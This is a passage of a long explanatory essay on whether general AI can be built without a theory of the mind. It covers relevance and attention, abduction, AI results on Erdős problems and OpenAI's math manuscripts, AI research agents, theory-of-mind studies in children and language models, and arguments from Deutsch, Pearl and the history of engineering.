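Noam Chomsky found a similar mystery in conversation. Sripada illustrates it with an example from his colleague Rick Lewis, in which you see a clown juggling iPhones on the way to class. You would immediately have something to say, and you would probably say something different to a child than to the owner of the phones. Chomsky calls this ability the creative aspect of language use, and describes such speech as "innovative, free from stimulus control, and also appropriate and coherent". It is hard to see how one mechanism could produce speech with all these properties. Seeing the clown does not trigger a particular remark the way a tap below the knee triggers a kick, but sentences chosen at random would hardly ever be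 about the clown.

In 1637 Descartes argued that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever someone said to it. Chomsky wrote in his 1968 book *Language and Mind* that science was no closer to understanding how people do this than Descartes had been. He has suggested that science may never understand it, because he thinks human minds, like those of other animals, have limits. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered fork, and people may likewise be unable to grasp some true theories.

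Chomsky may be right that there is a limit to how well people can explain speech, but that limit would stop engineers from building artificial general intelligence only if they needed the explanation.

### Does a working machine answer them?

Sripada, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, concludes from the success of language models that the abilities Fodor and Chomsky described are no longer completely mysterious. The models produce open-ended replies that fit what someone has just said and are often hard to tell from a person's. They also reason about many subjects and combine evidence from different sources. Sripada accepts that building something is not the same as understanding it. But researchers can inspect a working model, retrain it, damage parts of it and compare it with other models, and they can do very little of this to a person. He argues that language models at least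 prove there is one way to produce such speech. He also thinks that models and people have probably come to work by some of the same principles.

This is a good reply to Fodor's claim that computation cannot produce general reasoning. Most current language models handle relevance by a method called attention. At each step, the model gives every earlier token in its context window a score for how much it bears on the current one, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight for token i is

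wᵢ = e^sᵢ / Σ e^sⱼ

where sᵢ is its score. If three earlier tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Nobody writes rules for the scores, because training adjusts the parameters that produce them. The model compares all these tokens at once, and it draws on the knowledge in its parameters without searching through it fact by fact. Fodor's dilemma assumed that taking in everything would take too long, but that depends on doing it one item at a time. Brains also do a great deal in parallel.

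Fodor's other claim, that nobody understands how people do it, still holds, but researchers can now run new kinds of experiment. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday situations. In one example, a bowl of soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, but people often got this wrong, though they did well when the soup was on the stove. They also reasoned better about compass directions when the question concerned a city than when it concerned a painting, which should make no difference. Overall, people chose the right answer 71% of the time. A small open model from Google, gemma-4-12b, scored 61%, but it tended to get the same kinds of question wrong, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories.

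Studdiford and Lupyan then identified artificial neurons in the models that responded to the content of a question, such as the city or the painting, and others that responded to its abstract structure. They interfered with both kinds and found that the ones that responded to content were mainly responsible for the match between models and people. They concluded that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on matching patterns. If so, people find relevant beliefs partly because a familiar situation brings them to mind, and they go wrong when the situation resembles one where the answer is different.

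The researchers interfered only with the models, though, and different mechanisms can produce similar mistakes. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1, which scored 90%, matched people's answers less closely. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment showed how easy it is to misread the effects of disabling parts of a system. The proposal about people therefore still needs testing on people.

So Sripada's reply answers Fodor on whether computation can produce general reasoning, but it doesn't settle how people reason. Psychologists can now ask whether people use a mechanism like this one, instead of whether any mechanism could do what people do. The building argument depends only on whether machines can reason generally, and Fodor's argument no longer gives much reason to think they can't.

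### Abduction

Thinking of new ideas may still be a separate problem from judging relevance. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word "abduction" for reasoning from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. Suppose a baker's loaves come out flat. If she already knew her yeast was dead, and that dead yeast makes flat loaves, she could have deduced that they would be flat. If her last thirty loaves were flat, she can infer by induction that the next one will be too. When she looks at a flat loaf and suspects the yeast, she is using abduction, and she may be wrong.

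She has to think of possible explanations as well as choose between them, and Bayesian theories deal only with the choice. Suppose that on any given day there is a 2% chance that the yeast is dead and a 1% chance that the oven is faulty, and that dead yeast flattens 90% of loaves while a faulty oven flattens 30%. If a loaf comes out flat, dead yeast is six times as likely as a faulty oven, since (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.3) = 6. But if the real cause is that the water company has started adding more chlorine, this calculation can't identify it unless someone has already thought of chlorine as a possible cause.

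In his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Erik Larson used this gap to argue against AGI. He held that older AI programs worked by deduction from rules, that machine learning works by induction from examples, and that neither can be turned into abduction. Programs for medical diagnosis reason from symptoms to causes, but people have to list the causes first. Larson saw no path from current methods to AGI because human thought depends on abduction and no known method of machine inference supplies it. David Deutsch makes a related claim about creativity.

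Larson may be right that training is a kind of induction, but a trained network may be able to do more than the procedure that trained it. A network predicts the next sentence in a detective story or a doctor's notes better if it can produce the explanation that comes next. Today's language models readily suggest chlorine to the baker, but this does not refute Larson, because they may only be repeating what bakers have written for years. A fair test needs problems whose answers were not in the training data. The early ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to guess a hidden rule from a few examples, were an attempt at such a test, and unsolved problems in mathematics are a stricter one.

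### Open problems in mathematics

Even a problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, explained that he marked a problem as open when he did not know of a solution.

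Bloom later worked on a better test with Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed to him hardest and most interesting from the hundreds still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had $300 and 72 hours per conjecture, without human help or internet access, though it could consult a large collection of papers. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. With larger budgets, repeated attempts and different set-ups, Astra solved five in all, for more than $220,000 of computing. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the others.

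These scores probably understate what the models can do, since they get no credit for a correct idea until they have written it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

One of Astra's five solutions settled a question Erdős first asked in 1931 about sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number, N, can be. He conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the best known construction had brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that N can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small. Its proof builds larger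 and larger matrices with determinants that approach zero, and turns them into sets of this kind.

Mathematicians had tried to settle this for decades, so Astra can hardly have copied the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom warn, however, that a solution to an open problem may only combine known techniques in a way that people had missed, and experts need time to tell whether it contains an important new idea. The evidence is mixed. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

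Human mathematicians also combine known techniques, and people still call the results new ideas. To defend his argument against these results, Larson needs a standard of novelty that mathematicians meet and Astra does not. He could reply that mathematics is an unusually easy case, because someone else has stated the problem and a program can check the answer. That is a fair point, since the baker has no program to tell her when she has found the right explanation.

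### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of results, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but the company has not published the prompts, and outsiders cannot tell how hard the other problems were. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list had solutions, many of them from these manuscripts, according to Epoch AI's current results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

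Checking is far from complete. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

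A proof in Lean doesn't settle everything either. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, but a reader of the paper would be studying a different argument. Lean also can only check whether a proof is valid, not whether the idea behind it is new.

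The model may also have thought of some of the questions in the manuscripts itself. Several mathematicians suggested this because some of the problems were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have come up with them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did something that the Erdős test does not measure. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark covers solving problems but not finding them, and in much of mathematics finding the right question is the harder part.

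### Research without an answer to check

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research whose results can't be checked automatically. They gave the agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers by human researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

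The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from a repair to the software they ran on. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful one existed.

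The agents' early hypotheses were similar to the ones the authors had started with, so they could think of plausible ideas. They were much worse at judging those ideas. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis, dropped it after a weak test on a small dataset, and ended up with something less interesting. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

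The agents also misjudged criticism. They could ask another AI agent to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human experts considered most serious, but listed them among minor ones. The agents gave all the objections similar weight and mostly added caveats when they should have reconsidered the whole approach. This looks more like Fodor's problem than Larson's. Like the students who had read about the general and his army, the agents had the relevant facts but did not recognise how much they mattered.

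The study is small, and Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing. They may also have preferred their own approach. They repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Neither model is as strong at mathematics as GPT-6 Astra, which they did not test. They plan to try newer models on more papers.

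## How do people understand what others think?

An author who reads a critical review has to work out which objections the reviewer really cares about. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this badly. The task requires mindreading, which psychologists have tested in children for more than forty years. They know fairly precisely when one important part of it appears, but they still disagree about how people do it.

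### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test in 1983. A child follows a story in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks where he will look for his chocolate. The experimenter usually also asks where the chocolate is now and where Maxi put it, to check that the child has followed the story.

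The correct answer is the cupboard. A child who thought only about where the chocolate is would say the drawer. To say the cupboard, she apparently has to represent a belief she does not share and see that Maxi will act on it. If Maxi had watched his mother move the chocolate, the correct answer would be the drawer, and the child could get it right without thinking about his beliefs.

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined the results of 178 studies. Children aged two and a half were wrong more than 80% of the time. Guessing would have made them wrong only half the time, so they were consistently expecting Maxi to look where the chocolate really was. Children reached 50% correct at about 44 months and did reliably better than guessing from the age of four. Each extra year multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.94, so a child with even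 odds at 44 months would have about a 75% chance of answering correctly a year later.

Children did equally well whether Maxi was a puppet or a real person, and whether the experimenter asked where he would look or what he would think. They did better if someone had moved the chocolate to trick Maxi, or if it was gone by the time they were asked. But these changes helped children of all ages about equally, and the youngest still did no better than guessing. Young children were just as bad at reporting their own false beliefs. A child who opened a crayon box and found sweets often claimed she had expected sweets.

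### Four explanations

One explanation, which philosophers call the theory-theory, is that children develop a theory of how people work, much as scientists develop theories of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes the supposed theory as a theory of behaviour represented in the brain. A three-year-old's theory includes desires but not beliefs that can be wrong, so she predicts that Maxi will go to where the chocolate is because he wants it. At about four she revises the theory. Wellman and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind because performance improved with age however easy the experimenters made the task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* objects to calling mindreading "theory of mind" because the name assumes that this explanation is right.

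Simulation theorists think that a child doesn't need general knowledge about people to predict what Maxi will do. She imagines being in his position, wanting chocolate and having last seen it in the cupboard, and expects him to do what she would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) puts it as "We just do the ticking for them." On this view, a three-year-old fails because she doesn't set aside what she herself knows. The simplest version of the view has trouble explaining the crayon box, since a child should know her own mind better than Maxi's. But to remember a belief she has given up, she may also have to imagine a point of view she no longer has.

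Alan Leslie holds that people are born with a mechanism specialised for beliefs and desires, a module in Jerry Fodor's sense. He thinks young children have the concept of belief but struggle to select the right belief to attribute to someone. Wang and Leslie (2016), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the ‘Real Deal’?*, argue that the mechanism starts by assuming that other people share one's own beliefs. This is sensible because most everyday beliefs are true, but a child has to override it to pass the Maxi task. Wang and Leslie found this bias towards one's own beliefs in the eye movements of both preschoolers and adults. Adults understand that beliefs can be false, so the bias alone does not show that a child lacks the concept.

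The simplest explanation is that children learn rules about behaviour, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". A child could use that rule to answer "the cupboard" without any notion of belief. A child could also reach that answer with a cruder rule, that people who can't see a thing don't know where it is and will look in the wrong place. There are only two places to look, and the cupboard is the wrong one.

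The cruder rule would explain why children who have just begun to pass the false-belief task start to fail an easier one, in which the character sees the object being moved and so has a true belief. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) tested this in 165 children aged four to seven. In the basic version, a cat watches someone move a flower from one box to another, leaves and comes back. Among children who had passed the false-belief task, only 20% of answers were correct. In the rest, children said the cat would go to the empty box. The rule predicts this error because the returning cat cannot see into the boxes.

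Schidelko and Rakoczy suspected instead that the question was too easy. Four-year-olds have begun to wonder why people say things, and an adult who asks something so obvious may seem to be asking a trick question. So in another version they added a cow that missed the move, to give the questions a purpose. The cat still left and came back, so a child who used the rule should still have got the cat's belief wrong. Yet children did well on both animals, saying that the cow had a false belief and the cat a true one. This is good evidence against the cruder rule, but it doesn't show whether children use a theory, simulation or a module, because a child could use any of these to get both animals right.

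### Do infants pass?

If children are born with the concept of belief and fail Maxi's task only because it is too demanding, infants might pass a test that does not require an answer. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds passed such a test. The infants looked longer, as if surprised, when a woman reached for a toy in a place where she should not have expected it.

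Victoria Southgate and colleagues tested two-year-olds in 2007 by recording where they looked when a woman was about to reach for a ball. In their videos, the woman sits behind a panel with two windows and a box below each. A puppet hides the ball in one of the boxes, a light comes on and a sound plays, and she reaches through the window above that box. In the crucial video, the puppet takes the ball away altogether while her back is turned, so a child can't pick the correct window by looking towards the ball. The team tested 36 children and analysed 20, most of whom looked first at the window where the woman should have expected to find the ball.

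*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) did not reproduce the original result. It used the original videos with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, and two of the original authors took part. Of the 49 children who met the conditions for analysis, 22 looked first to the correct side, about what chance would give. This failure doesn't show that two-year-olds can't follow beliefs, because the videos barely got children to predict anything. Even in a practice video, where the woman had seen everything, only 49 of 90 children looked to the correct side beforehand.

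Findings from other methods have also been hard to replicate. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds on four non-verbal measures and could not reproduce the earlier findings on anticipatory looking or on how children communicate with a mistaken adult. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) report in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* that 18-month-olds seemed to have no clear expectation of what a person with a false belief would do. They suggest that children of this age may keep track of what others know and don't know without consistently representing what they believe.

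ManyBabies 2, a large collaboration between laboratories that included Baillargeon, then tested that simpler ability. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the eye movements of 703 adults showed that they distinguished between someone who knew where to look and someone who did not. The eye movements of 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. Zimmer, whose Munich dissertation covers the experiment, reports that toddlers looked even more strongly towards the same place when the character was ignorant. She suspects that the videos caused this result, since other studies have found that children in their second year are aware of what people know.

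*Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports a positive result from three experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months. One character wanted a certain toy, and other characters tried to help by opening boxes. When the helpers had not seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the helper who opened the box that used to hold the wanted toy. They seemed to give that helper credit for meaning well while acting on a false belief. However, toddlers might have made the same choice just by remembering where the helper had last seen the toy.

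So children clearly pass from about age four, but it is uncertain whether infants do. This uncertainty weakens the argument for an inborn module but doesn't refute it, because an inborn ability can take years to appear.

### Language models take the test

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that he had a research assistant write forty new stories so that models could not have memorised them, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman soon showed that a small change to a story could make a model fail. In one familiar story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate.

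In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and Llama models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on false beliefs and hints, but was worse at recognising when a speaker had unknowingly said something tactless. Further tests suggested that it could work out what the speaker did not know but tended not to commit to a conclusion. Small changes to a test are less likely to mislead models that reason before they answer, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026).

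A model can also pass theory-of-mind tests with little sign of reasoning about beliefs. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), researchers trained models on such tests by reinforcement learning. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to write out who believed what. Models with 3 billion or fewer also became accurate, even on new tests, but their written reasoning became shorter and less meaningful. These smaller models had probably learned regularities in how people construct the tests.

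### Acting on a belief

People mostly use mindreading to decide what to do, so a model that can state a belief but not use it lacks much of the ability. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures the difference as

Δ = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

Explicit questions are about what Maxi believes, while applied questions are about what he will do or whether it makes sense for him to do it. A model that scored 95% on explicit questions and 60% on applied ones would have a gap of 35 points. A model that scored 30% on both would have no gap, so the gap means little without the two scores. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues found that models often identified what a character knew but failed to predict her behaviour. In the studies that Wellman and colleagues combined, children did about equally well on questions about what Maxi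 would think and where he would look.

Games are a more demanding test because the player has to act on her guesses about an opponent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models on two games. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee wants to work if the employer inspects and shirk otherwise. The employer was a program that adapted to the player over 150 rounds.

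A simple player learns from her own winnings which choice pays. A better one estimates how often the employer inspects. If she puts the chance at 50% and he then inspects, she might raise it to 60%. A still better player also considers that the employer is learning from her choices. If she has just shirked, he will expect more shirking, so she might raise her estimate to 70% instead. Sohail and colleagues turned these strategies into formulas, and the third fitted people's choices best.

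They also told some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-5 already reasons before answering, so they didn't change its instructions.

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary instructions | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | worse than guessing |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | no better than guessing |
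| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | better than guessing |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |

People's average was between GPT-5's and the 27.8 that GPT-4.1 reached by predicting first, and was not statistically significantly different from either. All the other results were worse than people's. Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were less accurate than coin tosses, so a higher payoff does not always mean that a model understood its opponent better. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, and having to predict may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

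The other game was rock-paper-scissors. When models played, meaningless letters replaced the usual names. Opponents differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned. If a player often chooses rock, an opponent who reasons one step ahead plays paper. An opponent who reasons two steps ahead expects the player to foresee this and switch to scissors, so he plays rock. GPT-5 adjusted to the different opponents and did better than people, though the comparison favoured it somewhat because people had only three seconds for each choice. Sohail and colleagues ran the models between August and October 2025, so they did not test the stronger models released since.

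### The same doubt about a child

GPT-5's results count against the building argument, at least for this part of mindreading, because its developers could train it to anticipate an opponent without psychologists first agreeing on how people do it.

The recognition argument is stronger. To check whether a model infers what others think in the same way people do, a psychologist would first have to know how people do it, and there are at least four candidate explanations. The formulas in the inspection game don't solve this problem, because they describe a pattern of choices that a player could produce by using a theory about employers, by imagining being one, or by some method that no person uses.

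A defender of the models can reply that the same is true of children. Nobody has observed how a four-year-old arrives at the answer "the cupboard", and children's trouble with true beliefs shows that psychologists could have been wrong about four-year-olds for decades. Anyone who credits a child with understanding beliefs because of that one answer should also credit a model that gives it.

This is fair, but psychologists have more evidence about the child than one answer. Children who pass also tend to do well on other tasks about false beliefs, and they grow into adults who routinely work out what others think. Unlike a four-year-old, a language model has probably read hundreds of descriptions of Maxi and his chocolate. Researchers therefore have to show separately that passing the test is linked to the wider ability in models, and the gap between explicit and applied questions suggests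 that this link is sometimes weak.

Researchers can still make progress without agreeing on how mindreading works. Schidelko and Rakoczy ruled out a shortcut by using a situation in which the shortcut and an understanding of belief would lead to different answers. Ullman's transparent bag is a similar test for models. Psychologists can keep ruling out shortcuts this way in both children and machines, but without a theory of mindreading they can't be sure they have thought of them all.

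## Can a mind be built without being understood?

A defender of the building argument can accept that training has produced models which hold conversations and anticipate opponents, but still insist that the ability that makes a mind general is different. The physicist David Deutsch has long argued that this ability is creating new explanations, and that nobody will program it until philosophers understand it.

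### Deutsch on explanations

Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes, and a brain is a physical object. Yet in "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) republished in a shorter version, he wrote that the field had made no progress in sixty years. He blamed a mistaken philosophy, the common assumption that minds draw theories out of experience. Deutsch instead follows Karl Popper, who held that people guess at an explanation and then look for what is wrong with it, so that experience serves only to eliminate guesses.

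Deutsch also argues that training won't produce this ability. A programmer can specify a program that converts temperatures by stating the right output for each input, but she can't do this for one meant to explain dark matter, because anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already have thought of them. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applied similar reasoning to goals. He argued that chess programs have improved since Alan Turing designed one in 1948 because programmers confined them ever more tightly to moves likely to win, whereas an AGI could lose interest in winning or invent a different game. He concluded that programmers will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which would rule out current methods.

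*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the dark matter passage and objects that a program can check an explanation against the data even if nobody thought of it beforehand. For example, nobody could have listed in advance the acceptable proofs for Erdős's 1931 question about sets of numbers, but a computer could check the one that GPT-6 Astra found. Deutsch could reply that mathematics is special. Observations can rule out bad explanations of dark matter, but, as another participant pointed out, a search also needs some way to tell which of two wrong explanations is closer to the right one. This is a real difficulty, but human physicists face it too.

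Deutsch's own account of how people became creative is a bigger problem for his argument. He thinks that for hundreds of thousands of years natural selection favoured people who preserved their elders' knowledge, and that innovators gained almost nothing. But nobody can copy a complicated skill such as lighting a fire without guessing what each step is for, so good copiers had to be able to create explanations. If he is right, a process that rewarded faithful copying produced a general ability to think. Training a network to predict what people write also rewards a kind of copying, and it might produce that ability for the same reason. Deutsch can't rule this out just because the objective is fixed. He even considers evolving an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual world, and his main objection is that the experiment would cause vast suffering.

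David Deutsch has also agreed on evidence that would convince him. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that in a September 2025 conversation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that language models might solve the problem of quantum gravity within a few years. As a test, Altman proposed a future GPT-8 that solved it and could explain why it had picked the problem and how it had reached the answer. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. So he seems to accept that a trained model could turn out to have general intelligence before anyone has explained it.

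Deutsch thinks artificial general intelligence may be only one idea away, because the DNA of people and chimpanzees differs so little. A LessWrong participant replied that intelligence may need four ingredients, of which chimpanzees have three. In that case the difference in DNA measures only how far chimpanzees are from people, and computers could lack more of the ingredients.

### Learning from records

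Thomas builds on Deutsch's ideas in his paper on "error-centric intelligence" and argues that a lack of theory, not data, limits progress towards AGI. He defines an AGI as a system that can create and improve explanations without limit, and gives two reasons why more data won't produce one.

The first is a standard result from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causes. Suppose a clinic's records show that half its patients take a vitamin. Of those who take it, 80% are healthy, compared with 40% of the rest. Perhaps the vitamin works. Or perhaps it does nothing, and healthy people are more inclined to buy vitamins. The records would look exactly the same. But if the clinic gave the vitamin to everyone, 80% would be healthy in the first case and only 60% in the second, the same as before. In Pearl's notation,

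P(healthy | takes it) = 0.8

P(healthy | do(takes it)) = 0.8 or 0.6

where "do" means that someone makes it happen instead of just observing it. More records of the same kind would never show which number is right.

People face this limit as well as machines, and they get round it by experimenting or by reading about other people's experiments. A language model's training text describes many experiments, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of their own. Pearl's result therefore counts against learning only by watching, which is no longer how the most capable systems learn.

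Thomas's second reason is that training never changes what a network could become. Its design fixes a family of possible models,

H = {p_θ : θ ∈ Θ}

where θ stands for the parameters, Θ for all the values they can take, and p_θ for the predictions they give. Training picks one member of the family. In this respect Thomas compares a language model to a pocket calculator, whereas creating explanations without limit requires a system that can enlarge the family itself. But a network with billions of parameters has an enormous family, and brains have a more or less fixed design too. To turn this into an argument against AGI, someone would have to find an explanation that a person can create and that no member of the family can express. Thomas accepts that engineers enlarge the family when they add memory or new kinds of input. His complaint is that the engineers decide to do this, and the system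 does not.

Thomas calls his definitions conventions, and under them a system can be highly competent but have little intelligence. A machine that could do every job a person does might not be an AGI by his definition, though it would be by Gubrud's. Unlike some theorists, Thomas does not claim to have proved that learning human-level cognition from data is impossible.

### Evolution

A mind can exist without anyone first understanding how to make it. Life once came from lifeless matter, and natural selection later turned some of that life into people. Selection keeps whatever reproduces and involves no understanding. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that also draws on Deutsch, compares the hope that scaling will produce a mind to the old belief that maggots come from meat, but the origin of life weakens the comparison.

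Engineers still need a process that they have enough computing power to run. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons had done the equivalent of about 10⁴¹ computer operations. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, very large by the standards of 2025, is a hundred trillion times smaller. Engineers may need far less computation than evolution did, because a training algorithm calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter, while natural selection depends only on whether an animal reproduced. Selection also favoured armour and camouflage as readily as intelligence. But nobody knows how much computation these advantages save.

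Our own existence is also biased evidence about how easily minds evolve. Intelligent life might appear on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion, but either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it appeared. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed this bias in 2012, along with a partial way around it, which is to look at abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows are both good at solving problems, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and people, more than 500 million years ago, probably had a very simple nervous system. Flexible problem-solving therefore doesn't seem to be a fluke, but science could be, since it has appeared only once.

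### Steam engines and aeroplanes

Human engineers have also built things before anyone had a theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Among other things, the theory gave engineers a limit. The largest share of its heat that an engine can turn into work is

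1 − T_cold / T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 373 kelvins (100 °C) and surroundings at 293 kelvins (20 °C), the limit is about 21%. Newcomen's engine achieved about 1% at best, so later engineers had a lot of room for improvement, but he had no way to work out how much. He didn't work in complete ignorance, however. His engine condensed steam to leave a partial vacuum, and air pressure then pushed the piston down. Scientists had been demonstrating air pressure since the 1640s.

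The Wright brothers needed more. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated with the usual formula,

L = k S V² C

where S is the area of the wing in square feet, V is the speed in miles an hour, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air. Engineers took k to be 0.005. For 300 square feet of wing at 25 miles an hour, with C at 0.5, that gives a lift of 469 pounds. The brothers found that k was closer to 0.0033, which gives only 309. They went on to test as many as 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel, and they flew in 1903. A theory good enough to design wings from came about fifteen years later.

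So the Wrights succeeded without a full theory, but they had carefully measured lift, the quantity they needed to know. Developers of language models have a rough equivalent. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's average prediction error, the −log p used in training, falls by about a tenth each time developers efficiently use ten times as much computing power. This is a good guide to prediction error, but nobody can calculate from it which abilities a model will gain. Developers also have no way to measure general intelligence as directly as the Wrights measured lift.

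### The bitter lesson

Sutton's "bitter lesson" goes further than these examples, because it implies that building a theory of the mind into a machine can hold the machine back. Sutton described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had tried to program in what people know. This helped at first, but as computers became faster, systems that relied on search and learning overtook the ones built on human knowledge. In his view, researchers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover things for itself.

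But someone had to think of those methods. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, with an older kind called the LSTM. The LSTMs gained almost nothing from text more than about a hundred tokens back, while the transformers kept improving. More computing power would have been worth much less without the new design. Another example is temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. A program that uses it adjusts its predictions whenever the next moment turns out better or worse than predicted. As Transformer notes, researchers only later realised that the brain's dopamine system uses the same procedure. Sutton and Barto had borrowed from psychologists' studies of animal learning, so a partial theory of the mind helped, though a complete one wasn't necessary.

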